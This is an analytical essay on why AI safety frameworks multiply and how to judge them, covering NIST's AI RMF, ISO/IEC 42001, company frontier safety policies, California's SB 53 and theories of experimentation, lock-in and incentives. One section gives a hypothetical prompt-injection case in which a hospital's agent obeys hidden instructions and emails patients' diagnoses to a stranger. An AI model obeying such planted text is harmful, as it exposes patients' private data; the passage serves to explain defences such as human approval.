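# Why AI safety frameworks multiply and how to judge competing ones

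## What AI safety frameworks are and how many exist

An AI safety framework is a published document that sets out how organisations should identify, assess or manage the risks of AI. Governments, standards bodies, AI companies, universities and nonprofits write them, and more appear every year. A large developer in California may deal with four at once: its own safety policy, the state law that requires it to publish one, a European code it has signed, and an international standard its business customers ask about.

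Those four documents do different jobs, but comparisons of frameworks often mistakenly treat them as rivals. Sorting frameworks into seven kinds helps avoid this mistake.

### Seven kinds of framework

Statements of principles came first. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019. Under one of them, those who build or run AI systems should make people aware when they are interacting with one. Principles are rarely more concrete than that. To check compliance with a principle such as fairness, an outsider would first have to decide what counts as unfair.

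Risk taxonomies sort dangers into categories but impose no duties on anyone. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, collects these taxonomies. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the curators classify risks by how, when and why they occur, and by subject, using seven domains and 24 subdomains. A taxonomy's closest equivalent to a requirement is a rule for classifying cases. For example, Li and colleagues derived a taxonomy, recently added to the database, from 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI. Its users record the type of harm in each incident, how it came about and who suffered it.

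Process guides describe how to manage risk. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published in January 2023. Organisations use it voluntarily, and NIST issues no certificates. It divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage, and breaks these down into 72 outcomes that an organisation should reach. For example, an organisation should have a way to keep an inventory of its AI systems, with resources that match its risk priorities. The organisation decides what the inventory contains.

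The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than how its products perform. It is designed so that organisations can seek certification, a third party's written statement that they meet the standard. Accreditation bodies formally recognise certifiers as competent. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must write a "statement of applicability" that names the controls it needs and justifies including or omitting each control in the annex. An auditor can check that the statement exists, that its reasons are sound and that staff do what it describes, but this does not involve testing whether the company's model would help somebody build a weapon.

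Security control lists apply to individual systems. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten most serious weaknesses in applications that run on large language models, with countermeasures. One countermeasure to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, is to require a person's approval before the system takes a high-risk action. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American nonprofit MITRE, also pairs techniques with mitigations. One mitigation is to limit the number of queries a user can make, to guard against someone copying a model by harvesting its answers. An engineer can test directly whether such a control is in place.

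A frontier safety framework is a company's own published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Typically, the company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and commits to safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, collects the wording of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company decides what "sufficiently" means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the policies also differ in how they define tiers of risk, how often the company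 tests, and whether its last resort is to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or only to pause development.

Companies wrote most of these policies after promising to do so. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable.

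Since then, some governments have turned the promise into a legal duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a "large frontier developer" must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the term covers a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that there are roughly five to eight such companies. The law also requires companies to report certain safety incidents and protects whistleblowers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company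 that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Zhu (2026) examines this duty in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers revise their frameworks.

California's SB 53 requires companies to set thresholds but lets them choose where. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach because developers hold most of the technical expertise, while the disclosures give government something to check. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is stricter in one respect, because it requires signatories to use measurable risk tiers, with at least one above the level their model has already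 reached. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for the state, rather than companies, to set baseline standards, with independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. As of November 2026, these are only recommendations.

One kind of framework can also incorporate another. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework, which points it to documents such as the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. A developer could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, follow the OWASP list and publish a frontier safety framework with little duplication. It could also hold the certificate without having any capability thresholds. So we can't sensibly say whether ISO/IEC 42001 or OpenAI's policy is better without first specifying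 what the document is for.

### How many there are

The number of AI safety frameworks depends on which kinds of documents are counted. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found 84, but it predates the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and every frontier safety framework. Télécom Paris, a French engineering school, has a larger collection of AI ethics documents. AGORA, an archive run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers laws and standards. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* classifies AGORA's documents by the risks they cover.

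| Collection | Count | As of | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 2019 | A document of ethical principles or guidelines for AI |
| Télécom Paris | 436 | Version 2.0 | An AI ethics document that meets the inclusion rules |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 74 | December 2025 | A source that classifies the risks of AI |
| AGORA, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's map | Over 1,000 | March 2026 | A law, regulation, standard or similar text about AI |
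| METR | 12 | December 2025 | A company with a frontier safety framework |
| Zhu | 43 | September 2026 | A text of a frontier safety framework, revisions included |

A sum of these figures would be meaningless, because one row is a count of companies and the others are counts of texts. Some of the texts also overlap. AGORA includes California (2025), the text of SB 53, so a total would include both the law and the policies that companies publish to obey it. The two counts of 43 are unrelated. One is the size of the MIT repository when it opened in August 2024, and the other is the number of texts that Zhu gathered from twelve companies two years later.

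The number of frameworks depends largely on the rules for what to include. Télécom Paris gathered 730 documents and kept 436, so two people could describe the same collection with figures nearly 300 apart. The MIT repository uses the word "framework" broadly. Its December 2025 additions include a research agenda with 18 open challenges in making language models safe, and a British government discussion paper written for a summit. They also include a six-stage risk management framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which is clearly a framework but is not among METR's twelve.

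The growth of a collection is a poor guide to how fast people are publishing frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Repository grew from 43 frameworks to 56 in December 2024, 65 in April 2025 and 74 in December 2025. (The page announcing the last nine still gives the total as 65, so the older figure keeps circulating.) These counts track when the curators found and coded frameworks. Five of the nine added in December 2025 date from 2023 or 2024, so the drop from thirteen additions in four months to nine in eight doesn't show that publication slowed. The repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) announced an update for every quarter of 2025, but the curators' version history shows only two that year.

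AGORA has the same problem on a larger scale. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) says the number of governance documents "continues to grow rapidly". That is very likely true, but the archive is weak evidence for it. An earlier pilot by CSET and the MIT group covered over 950 documents and the 2026 map covers over 1,000, but the difference could come from new laws or from staff working through a backlog. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* acknowledges that the archive is still missing many documents within its scope, and that it deliberately excludes laws of general application, such as civil rights law, even where they bind AI developers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that most of the texts are English-language government proposals from the United States, the majority of them federal, and should not be treated as representative of the world. The archive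 also includes proposals whether or not they became law.

Frontier safety frameworks are the only kind few enough to count properly, and their growth looks far from steady. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with one in September 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. Zhu dates a framework by the Korean company Naver to June of that year, so the count depends on how a framework is defined or on who did the search. By the dates in Zhu's corpus, seven more companies published frameworks between 3 and 17 February 2025. Meta was first and NVIDIA last, with G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere in between. The Paris summit, the deadline the Seoul signatories had accepted, fell in the same period. METR (2025) listed twelve companies by March.

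Zhu's study, published in September 2026, still found twelve frameworks, although SB 53 had been in force for eight months. This is not very surprising, because the law reaches perhaps eight companies, and most of them presumably had a framework already. The lists of frameworks also rely on the twenty Seoul signatories. Twelve of these had published frameworks by the time of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, and six had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The other two were borderline, and METR would have counted fourteen if it had accepted them. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

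The number of texts per company has grown since early 2025. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and five came out between February and July 2026. Legal deadlines probably explain part of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, and had revised it three times by July 2026. Zhu classes it as a companion document and leaves it out of the 43.

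The count of 43 consists of 31 labelled versions, nine files that companies replaced without changing the label, and three Korean-language texts from Naver. The versions also differ in how much new content they contain. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. By that measure, Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, and five between 3.0 and 3.1. Each of these revisions adds one to a count of versions and nothing to a count of companies.

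### Four explanations and three tests

AI safety frameworks may be multiplying for four reasons, and more than one may apply. Users may have different needs, as a hospital buying software and a laboratory training a frontier model do. Authors may gain citations, influence or clients from writing a framework, whether or not anybody follows it. Certification markets may create demand, because auditors and consultants need a standard to sell their services against. Organisations may also copy one another to look legitimate, which is part of what sociologists call isomorphism, where organisations in the same field become alike through coercion, imitation or shared professional norms. The reason matters to anyone deciding whether to adopt a new framework, because it probably fills a gap if users' needs drive the growth, but may not if the other explanations are right. Three tests help in judging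 a framework, whatever its origin. The first is independent validation, meaning that people who gain nothing from the result have tested the framework or an organisation's compliance with it. The second is evidence that organisations use the framework and that using it changes what they do. The third is predictive value, meaning how well the framework's categories or ratings anticipate which harms occur, and where.

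## The view that different users need different frameworks

The most favourable explanation for the growth in frameworks is that organisations do different things with AI and so need different guidance. Variety may also be useful among organisations with the same needs. While nobody knows which rules work, people learn more by trying several frameworks than by adopting a single standard, and a standard chosen too early may be hard to replace.

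### One leak, three frameworks

Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent that answers patients' messages and can look up their records. An attacker sends it a message containing hidden instructions, and the agent emails a list of patients and their diagnoses to a stranger.

The company that trained the model may have a frontier safety framework, but it would help little here. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological, cybersecurity, and loss of control. A leak from one hospital is far too small to count as catastrophic. This limit seems reasonable, since Meta wrote the framework for large-scale dangers from the model itself and can't see how each customer has connected the model to its records.

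The hospital's security team has to decide what to change in the system. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) includes a questionnaire to help with this. According to BetaNews' *Google launches new AI risk assessment tool*, a team that fills it in gets a report of the specific risks to its system, such as prompt injection or data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). The report gives a reason and suggested controls for each risk. After this leak, an obvious control would be to require a person's approval before the agent emails outside addresses.

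The hospital's managers have to decide whether to buy the agent, who is responsible for it, and what to tell patients. *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), from the Australian government's National AI Centre, sets out six practices for such decisions. They include naming who is accountable, understanding how the system affects people, and sharing essential information. The guidance labels which practices matter most to deployers (organisations that use AI systems) and which matter most to developers.

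These three documents overlap little, and the hospital would be worse off without either of the last two. But the example only justifies one framework for each job, not twelve different policies for twelve developers with similar models and similar worries about weapons and cyberattacks.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a single framework suits some systems better than others. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, had a language model play four roles at a consumer lender, from senior executive to the person who owns the system. In each role it applied NIST's AI RMF to three hard cases, such as an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group. Half the trials involved a conventional model that scores loan applicants, and half a chatbot-style copilot that helps staff assess them. A language model graded the 120 responses. The AI RMF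 fitted the scoring model better. A scoring model has thresholds and reasons for refusal that someone can check, whereas much of the copilot's risk lies in how much staff rely on it.

Simons and Broniatowski did not aim to predict how real staff would behave, and language models both wrote and graded the answers, so the study is weak evidence about real lenders. One of its results also raises a problem for the view that users need more tailored frameworks. In every role, the simulated staff could generally turn the AI RMF into tasks for themselves. Their difficulty was getting the results to someone with the authority to act on them, and a framework tailored to staff without that authority would not give it to them.

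### Learning by experiment

A well-developed theory called experimentalist governance supports running several trials at once. Charles Sabel of Columbia Law School and Jonathan Zeitlin of the University of Amsterdam drew it from the European Union. Their *Learning from Difference* describes how member states and EU institutions jointly set goals, such as "good water status", for national ministries and regulators to pursue, and agree on how to measure progress.

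Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define the arrangement by four features:

1. Central and local bodies, with outside stakeholders, agree on provisional goals and on ways to measure progress.
2. Local bodies have broad discretion over how to pursue the goals.
3. In return, they report regularly and take part in a peer review, which compares their results with those of bodies that used other methods.
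4. The participants periodically revise the goals, measures and procedures in response to the review.

Sabel and Zeitlin recommend giving local bodies discretion where people can only find effective solutions by trying them, and where no single actor can impose one. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Local bodies earn this discretion by letting others compare their results, so the theory doesn't endorse variety for its own sake. Sabel and Simon, in *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, describe the same arrangement within one country, where central government gives local units freedom and measures their performance so that standards can improve.

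The best-known application to AI is the "trust but verify" approach behind California's SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they regulate too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting later laws draw on companies' disclosures and on what government bodies find when they check them.

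The phrase comes from Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024. They support it with the history of the tobacco industry, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while manufacturers publicly stressed uncertainty. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) praised SB 53 as a blueprint for generating evidence. Because Singer helped write all three, they are better read as one developing argument than as independent support for each other.

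SB 53 has some of the features that Sabel and Zeitlin require. The state sets a general goal and companies choose their methods. Brookings notes that companies must also update their frameworks annually and send regulators quarterly summaries. The law is weakest on comparison, because each company picks its own thresholds. Two companies' reports needn't measure the same thing, so a regulator would struggle to tell which approach had worked better.

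### How an early standard can lock in

The worry about settling on a standard too soon comes from economics. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) modelled technologies that become more valuable as more people use them. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces Arthur's numbers for a case where the worse option wins. The table shows what an adopter gains from each option, depending on how many people have already adopted it.

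| Previous adopters of the option | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from option A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Gain from option B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person to choose would get 10 from A or 4 from B, and so picks A. That makes A slightly better for the next person, while B, which still has no users, stays at 4. After 90 people have chosen A, the next person would get 19 from A or 4 from B, and picks A too. If the first 90 had all chosen B, that person would get 31 from B. The group ends up with the worse option even though nobody made a mistake.

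In another version of the model, some users gain 2 more from A and others gain 2 more from B, and each option's value rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even the people better suited to B choose A. A popular general framework could crowd out a specialised one in the same way, even though some users need the specialised one.

The economic historian Paul David listed three conditions that produce lock-in: parts that have to fit together, benefits from using what others use, and investments that are hard to reverse. His example was the QWERTY keyboard. Typing schools happened to teach touch typing on QWERTY first, so offices bought QWERTY machines for the trained typists, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices used it. Trained auditors, contract clauses and compliance software could lock in an AI standard in a similar way.

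Economists dispute how often this leads to a bad result. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that people who can see a better option coming have good reason to steer others towards it. The owner of B, for example, could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. They also showed that the evidence for a much faster keyboard came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 6 per cent at most. Puffert replies that the important cases are ones where people can't foresee the payoffs, and that lock-in may happen before anyone learns them. His reply applies well to AI frameworks, since nobody yet knows their payoffs.

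Even so, lock-in is probably weaker for frameworks than for keyboards or railway gauges, because a company can follow two frameworks at once and publishers can revise them. The risk is greater once a legislature writes detailed rules into law. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warns that specific rules may become outdated and lock in poor practices because they are hard to update. But lawmakers can guard against this without having many frameworks. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) works out how specifically legislation, regulation and voluntary standards should each define nine safety practices. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) favours open-ended standards that let regulators respond to new information. A single loosely worded standard would meet either paper's recommendations.

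Waiting can also lock in a poor choice. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the early internet, whose designers built it for a small, trusted community and paid little attention to security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, spread to 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents, and the underlying weaknesses survived into the commercial internet.

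AI governance may already have some lock-in. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. So the format Anthropic introduced in 2023 has shaped legislation, though there is still little evidence about how well it prevents harm.

### Have weak frameworks disappeared?

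If different needs and experimentation drive the growth in frameworks, then frameworks should differ where their users' needs differ, weak ones should disappear, and someone should be comparing results. Comparing the frameworks' texts, as a later section does, is the most direct test of the first prediction. CSET found that risks from multiple AI systems interacting were among the least covered in its archive of governance documents, which is surprising if authors are responding to need. However, the archive consists mostly of government proposals, so it is weak evidence about private frameworks.

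Several frameworks have been replaced or combined, but rarely because of their results. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) had ten "guardrails". Thirteen months later, the government replaced it with guidance from the National AI Centre that has six practices. White & Case's *Australia launches new AI guidance* called such an early change "somewhat surprising". The department said that industry had asked for clearer and simpler advice. The new guidance incorporates all the old practices, so the government evidently hadn't found that any of them failed. But it did split the guidance into a version for beginners and a more technical one for organisations expanding their use of AI, as we would expect if different users need different frameworks.

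OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced that a group of more than 40 industry partners would maintain and expand a risk map built from Google's SAIF. The donation should reduce duplication, but it doesn't mean that SAIF had failed.

Governments have withdrawn other frameworks for reasons unrelated to their results. South Africa published a draft national AI policy in April 2026 and formally withdrew it in June because AI had invented some of its references, ITWeb reported. Colorado's 2024 AI law required risk management programmes and impact assessments, but a law signed in May 2026 replaced both with disclosure duties, according to the compliance site Tech Jack Solutions. A commentary by two lawyers, summarised by PYMNTS, treats Colorado's change as part of a wider retreat from AI regulation in the United States, Canada and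 Britain.

Anthropic's revision of its own policy comes closest to learning from experience. When it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of use had taught it about the policy's "benefits and its shortcomings". But Anthropic was evaluating its own policy, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a company drops a commitment because it didn't work or because it became burdensome. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) takes the less charitable view in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, saying that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments over the past two years.

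Forestry has a better record of comparison. The Forest Stewardship Council began certifying sustainable forestry in the early 1990s, and business-led rivals followed. Sabel and Zeitlin recount how retailers, government purchasers and industry associations publicly compared the schemes. Under this pressure, the business-led schemes raised their standards and the Council made certification cheaper and more practical, although some important differences remained. The schemes' rules and governance converged, but Sabel and Zeitlin give no evidence about what happened to the forests.

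### The main objection and the reply

Experiments are useful only if someone measures the outcomes and abandons what fails. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that older theories of gradual reform assume decision-makers learn the consequences of each step. This is difficult with AI because its harms are often hard to observe, so the paper proposes checking whether an institution responds differently after a revision or has only restated its commitments.

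SB 53 is open to this objection. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law binds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The law can also miss the incidents a government would most want to learn from. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reported that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside the law, which state senator Scott Wiener called a mistake.

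Companies also benefit from discretion even if nobody learns from it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law preserves flexibility in how developers implement safety measures. Ditta, in an article for the Harvard Kennedy School, describes the worry that companies that help write the rules will favour themselves. Sabel accepts that risk but still regards regulated organisations as "co-designers" of the rules, because experimentalism relies on what they know.

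Defenders of SB 53 reply that it is a beginning. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California still needs stronger evaluation and assessment, and better reporting of serious incidents to the government. This largely concedes the objection, and their case now depends on whether the state makes those improvements. ARI (2026) proposes a federal approach in which developers would keep their own frameworks, but each framework would have to meet minimum federal standards, with independent checks on compliance. ARI presents this as a remedy for leaving safety to companies, but it is closer to Sabel and Zeitlin's design than SB 53 is, because common standards would give regulators something to compare. It would also bring back the risk of lock-in, since someone would have to choose the minimum standards before the evidence is available.

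## The view that frameworks multiply because authors gain from writing them

An author can gain from publishing a framework even if nobody follows it. If this is common, it would explain why new frameworks appear where users already have one, and why people so rarely abandon one after poor results. There is good evidence of such gains for some kinds of author, but almost none for others.

### What authors gain

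British universities are the best-documented case. Their public funding depends partly on the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic review of their research. According to the University of Essex's *Impact in the Research Excellence Framework*, the results inform how the government distributes about £2 billion a year. The REF scores research partly on its impact outside academia, which universities show by submitting case studies. Impact counted for 25 per cent of the result in 2021, up from 20 per cent in 2014, according to Times Higher Education's *REF 2021* (2022).

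One such case study, the University of Oxford's *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, is about the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who chaired AI4People. This project compared existing statements of AI ethics, reduced 47 principles to five, and published these in 2018 as a new framework. As evidence of its impact, Oxford cited a letter from a member of the House of Lords and European Union guidelines that refer to Floridi's work. This is evidence that policymakers read the framework, but it doesn't show whether any AI system became fairer. The case study also doesn't show how much money the framework brought in, or whether Floridi was thinking of the REF when writing it.

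The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes similar figures about itself. It reports more than 360 citations, 370,000 website users, 4,500 inbound links and 500 expressions of interest in collaboration.

Consultancies and software vendors presumably gain clients. Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance, used the MIT group's work to build a framework that connects more than 100 regulations to more than 100 controls. Customers only need such a product because there are so many rules to connect. The consulting firm Deloitte has its own Trustworthy AI Framework, and it would be surprising if this didn't help it to sell advice. Still, that a published framework wins clients is conjecture. (Some firms also earn fees from audits and certificates, which is a separate motive.)

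Non-profits and others that rely on outside funding can use a framework to ask for it. UMBC Training, which is linked to a public university in Maryland, found well over 100 frameworks and related documents and concluded that these confused organisations. It proposed a searchable database and an AI tool that would recommend an "ideal blend" of existing frameworks to each user, and it asked for partners and money to build them. Each blend would in effect be another framework. An excess of frameworks can therefore be used to argue for funding more, although it is unknown whether any funder was persuaded.

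The idea that governments gain influence abroad from writing frameworks is also mostly conjecture. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes governments and companies shaping the rules together while governments also compete with other countries. OpenAI's August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* comes closer to a documented case. It recommended that California treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice. A European document would then have set the terms for companies in California, which would be real influence, but this doesn't show that the EU wrote the code to gain it.

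### Companies and the law

Companies gain most clearly, because their frameworks can shape the laws they will have to obey. SB 53 built on companies' frameworks, and Brookings observes that much of the law codifies practices major companies already claim to follow. A company whose practices become law can comply at little expense, while its rivals have to change theirs.

Anthropic openly made a version of this argument when, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, it said the bill would stop rivals from dropping safety commitments to gain an edge. That could serve both the public interest and Anthropic's. Lawfare notes that the law also compels transparency from developers that had fallen short of good practice, and cites xAI, which had been criticized for opaque safety testing. The worry about backsliding is also reasonable. When Anthropic revised its own policy in February 2026, GovAI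 was concerned that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs.

Some supporters of these policies always expected them to lead to law. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter wrote that the case for such policies "heavily depends on them translating into regulation", and that this was now extremely unlikely. SB 53 was already in force, but it lets companies choose their own thresholds, so the commenter presumably had stricter rules in mind.

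A company might also publish a framework to prevent a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this strategy. In the model, people who want regulation must bear the cost of organising politically, and companies can discourage them by voluntarily doing part of what a law would require.

Suppose, for example, that a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost 4. If companies do nothing, people campaign, because the public ends up 6 better off. If companies voluntarily take measures worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost, so people don't campaign. The companies avoid the strict law, and the public gains 7 instead of 6.

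Maxwell and colleagues supported the theory with data on toxic chemicals. They used growth in conservation group membership as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that firms responded by reducing their releases. So self-regulation for selfish reasons can produce real improvements.

AI differs because the public can't easily measure what a voluntary framework achieves, whereas a chemical release can be weighed. If people believe a framework is worth 7 when it is really worth 1, they still stay at home and end up with 1 instead of 6. Floridi's *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect in the International Governance* warns of a similar "governance illusion", in which declarations and committees lead the public to believe that somebody is dealing with the problem, and so reduce the pressure for binding rules.

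However, the public record suggests that AI companies have tried to shape laws more often than to prevent them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Anthropic raised concerns about SB 1047, an earlier California bill, then helped to shape the final version, which its chief executive cautiously supported. Anthropic also opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws. OpenAI took no public stance on SB 53 and warned California against adding to a "patchwork" of state rules, but a year later it was proposing amendments to the law. *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company now favoured "compatible" state laws that could become the basis for national rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,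 2026) covered the same change. Voluntary frameworks may still have pre-empted some laws by discouraging bills that nobody then proposed.

A company can also choose commitments that require nothing new of it. In 2019 Floridi named this "ethics shopping". An organisation picks, adapts or rewrites principles to justify what it already does, when it should be changing its behaviour to meet a public standard. The more frameworks there are, the easier this becomes. IBM may be an example, since it responded to its Seoul promise with a summary of its existing governance practices. OpenAI's letter to California partly fits the description too. It proposed that both the European code and agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation should count as compliance. OpenAI had already signed the code, and it described itself as one of the first large language model companies to partner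 with the federal government (OpenAI, 2025).

But a company with good practices would also choose a framework that matched them and object to proving the same thing three times. To identify ethics shopping, an outsider needs to know what the company did before it chose a framework and whether those practices were good enough.

### A publishing game

Competition for credit can produce too many frameworks even if every author would prefer fewer. Suppose two authors, A and B, can each publish their own framework or join a shared one. The table shows invented payoffs, listing A's first. The payoffs could stand for citations, clients or anything else the authors want.

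| | B publishes | B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A joins | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B joins, A gets 4 from publishing and 3 from joining. If B publishes, A gets 2 from publishing and only 1 from joining, because B takes most of the credit. So A does better by publishing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both publish and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had joined.

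Authors who deal with each other repeatedly may share a framework instead of each publishing their own. Suppose two authors each join a shared framework until the other breaks away, and then publish alone for good. An author who breaks away gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. Joining is therefore at least as good as breaking away if there is always at least an even chance of another round. Members of a standards committee may work together for years, but a consultancy and a university group may never meet again, so we should expect more sharing inside standards bodies than outside them.

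The game also changes if users want their suppliers and regulators to work from the same document. More people would then use a shared framework, and its authors would gain more from it. Suppose this adds 2 to each author's payoff when both join, so that each gets 5. If B joins, A now does better by joining (5) than by publishing (4). If B publishes, A still does better by publishing (2) than by joining (1). Neither author can gain by switching alone, whether they share one framework or have two separate ones. This is now a coordination problem, and A should join if it thinks B is at least as likely to join as not.

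Farrell and Saloner (1985) showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that the benefits of compatibility can trap an industry in an inferior standard when firms have incomplete information, even if a better standard is available. They called this "excess inertia". It does not occur when firms have identical preferences and complete information. Two framework authors could get stuck in a similar way. Each would join if sure the other would, but neither is sure, so both keep publishing.

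Farrell and Saloner also consider how far communication can solve the problem, and people who write AI frameworks can talk to one another. Google donated its SAIF risk map to an industry coalition, which suggests that they sometimes succeed. But a shared framework would carry the risk of lock-in, and Farrell and Saloner were concerned about that risk rather than about having too many separate standards.

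Which version of the game is more realistic depends on how easily users can translate between frameworks. Products like Credo AI's make it easier to work with many frameworks, which helps users but gives authors less reason to share a framework.

Floridi describes a trap among international bodies that resembles the first version. Each body issues principles to show that it is relevant, and none intends harm, but together they issue so many that each one carries less weight. Floridi also believes that powerful companies deliberately prolong the confusion because weak rules suit them. This would be hard to prove from the documents because, as Floridi points out, a vague, non-binding declaration looks the same whether it came from failed coordination or deliberate manipulation.

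### Why managers want something new

The publishing game depends on new frameworks attracting attention. *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) offers a reason why they would. Shareholders, employees and others expect managers to use efficient methods and keep improving them. When nobody can tell which methods work, managers can meet these expectations by adopting whichever ones people currently consider most advanced. No method seems new for long, so managers need a steady supply of new ones.

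Consultancies, business schools, management gurus and the business press meet this demand. In Abrahamson's account, they create many techniques and select the ones they expect managers to want. They then work out how to present these as progress and publicise them. A supplier looks out of date if it is slow to do this, so it has a reason to publish something even when the existing techniques are adequate.

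Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a meeting where workers discuss how to improve the quality of what they make. Nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting quality circles between 1980 and 1982. The number of articles about them grew quickly, began to fall after 1983, and by 1986 was back where it had started. One survey found that more than 80 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted them in the 1980s had abandoned them by 1987.

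If AI frameworks are a fashion, organisations should eventually abandon many of them. Existing collections can't show whether this is happening, because they count published documents and don't track how many organisations still use each one. Repeated surveys of users, like those on quality circles, would be a much better test.

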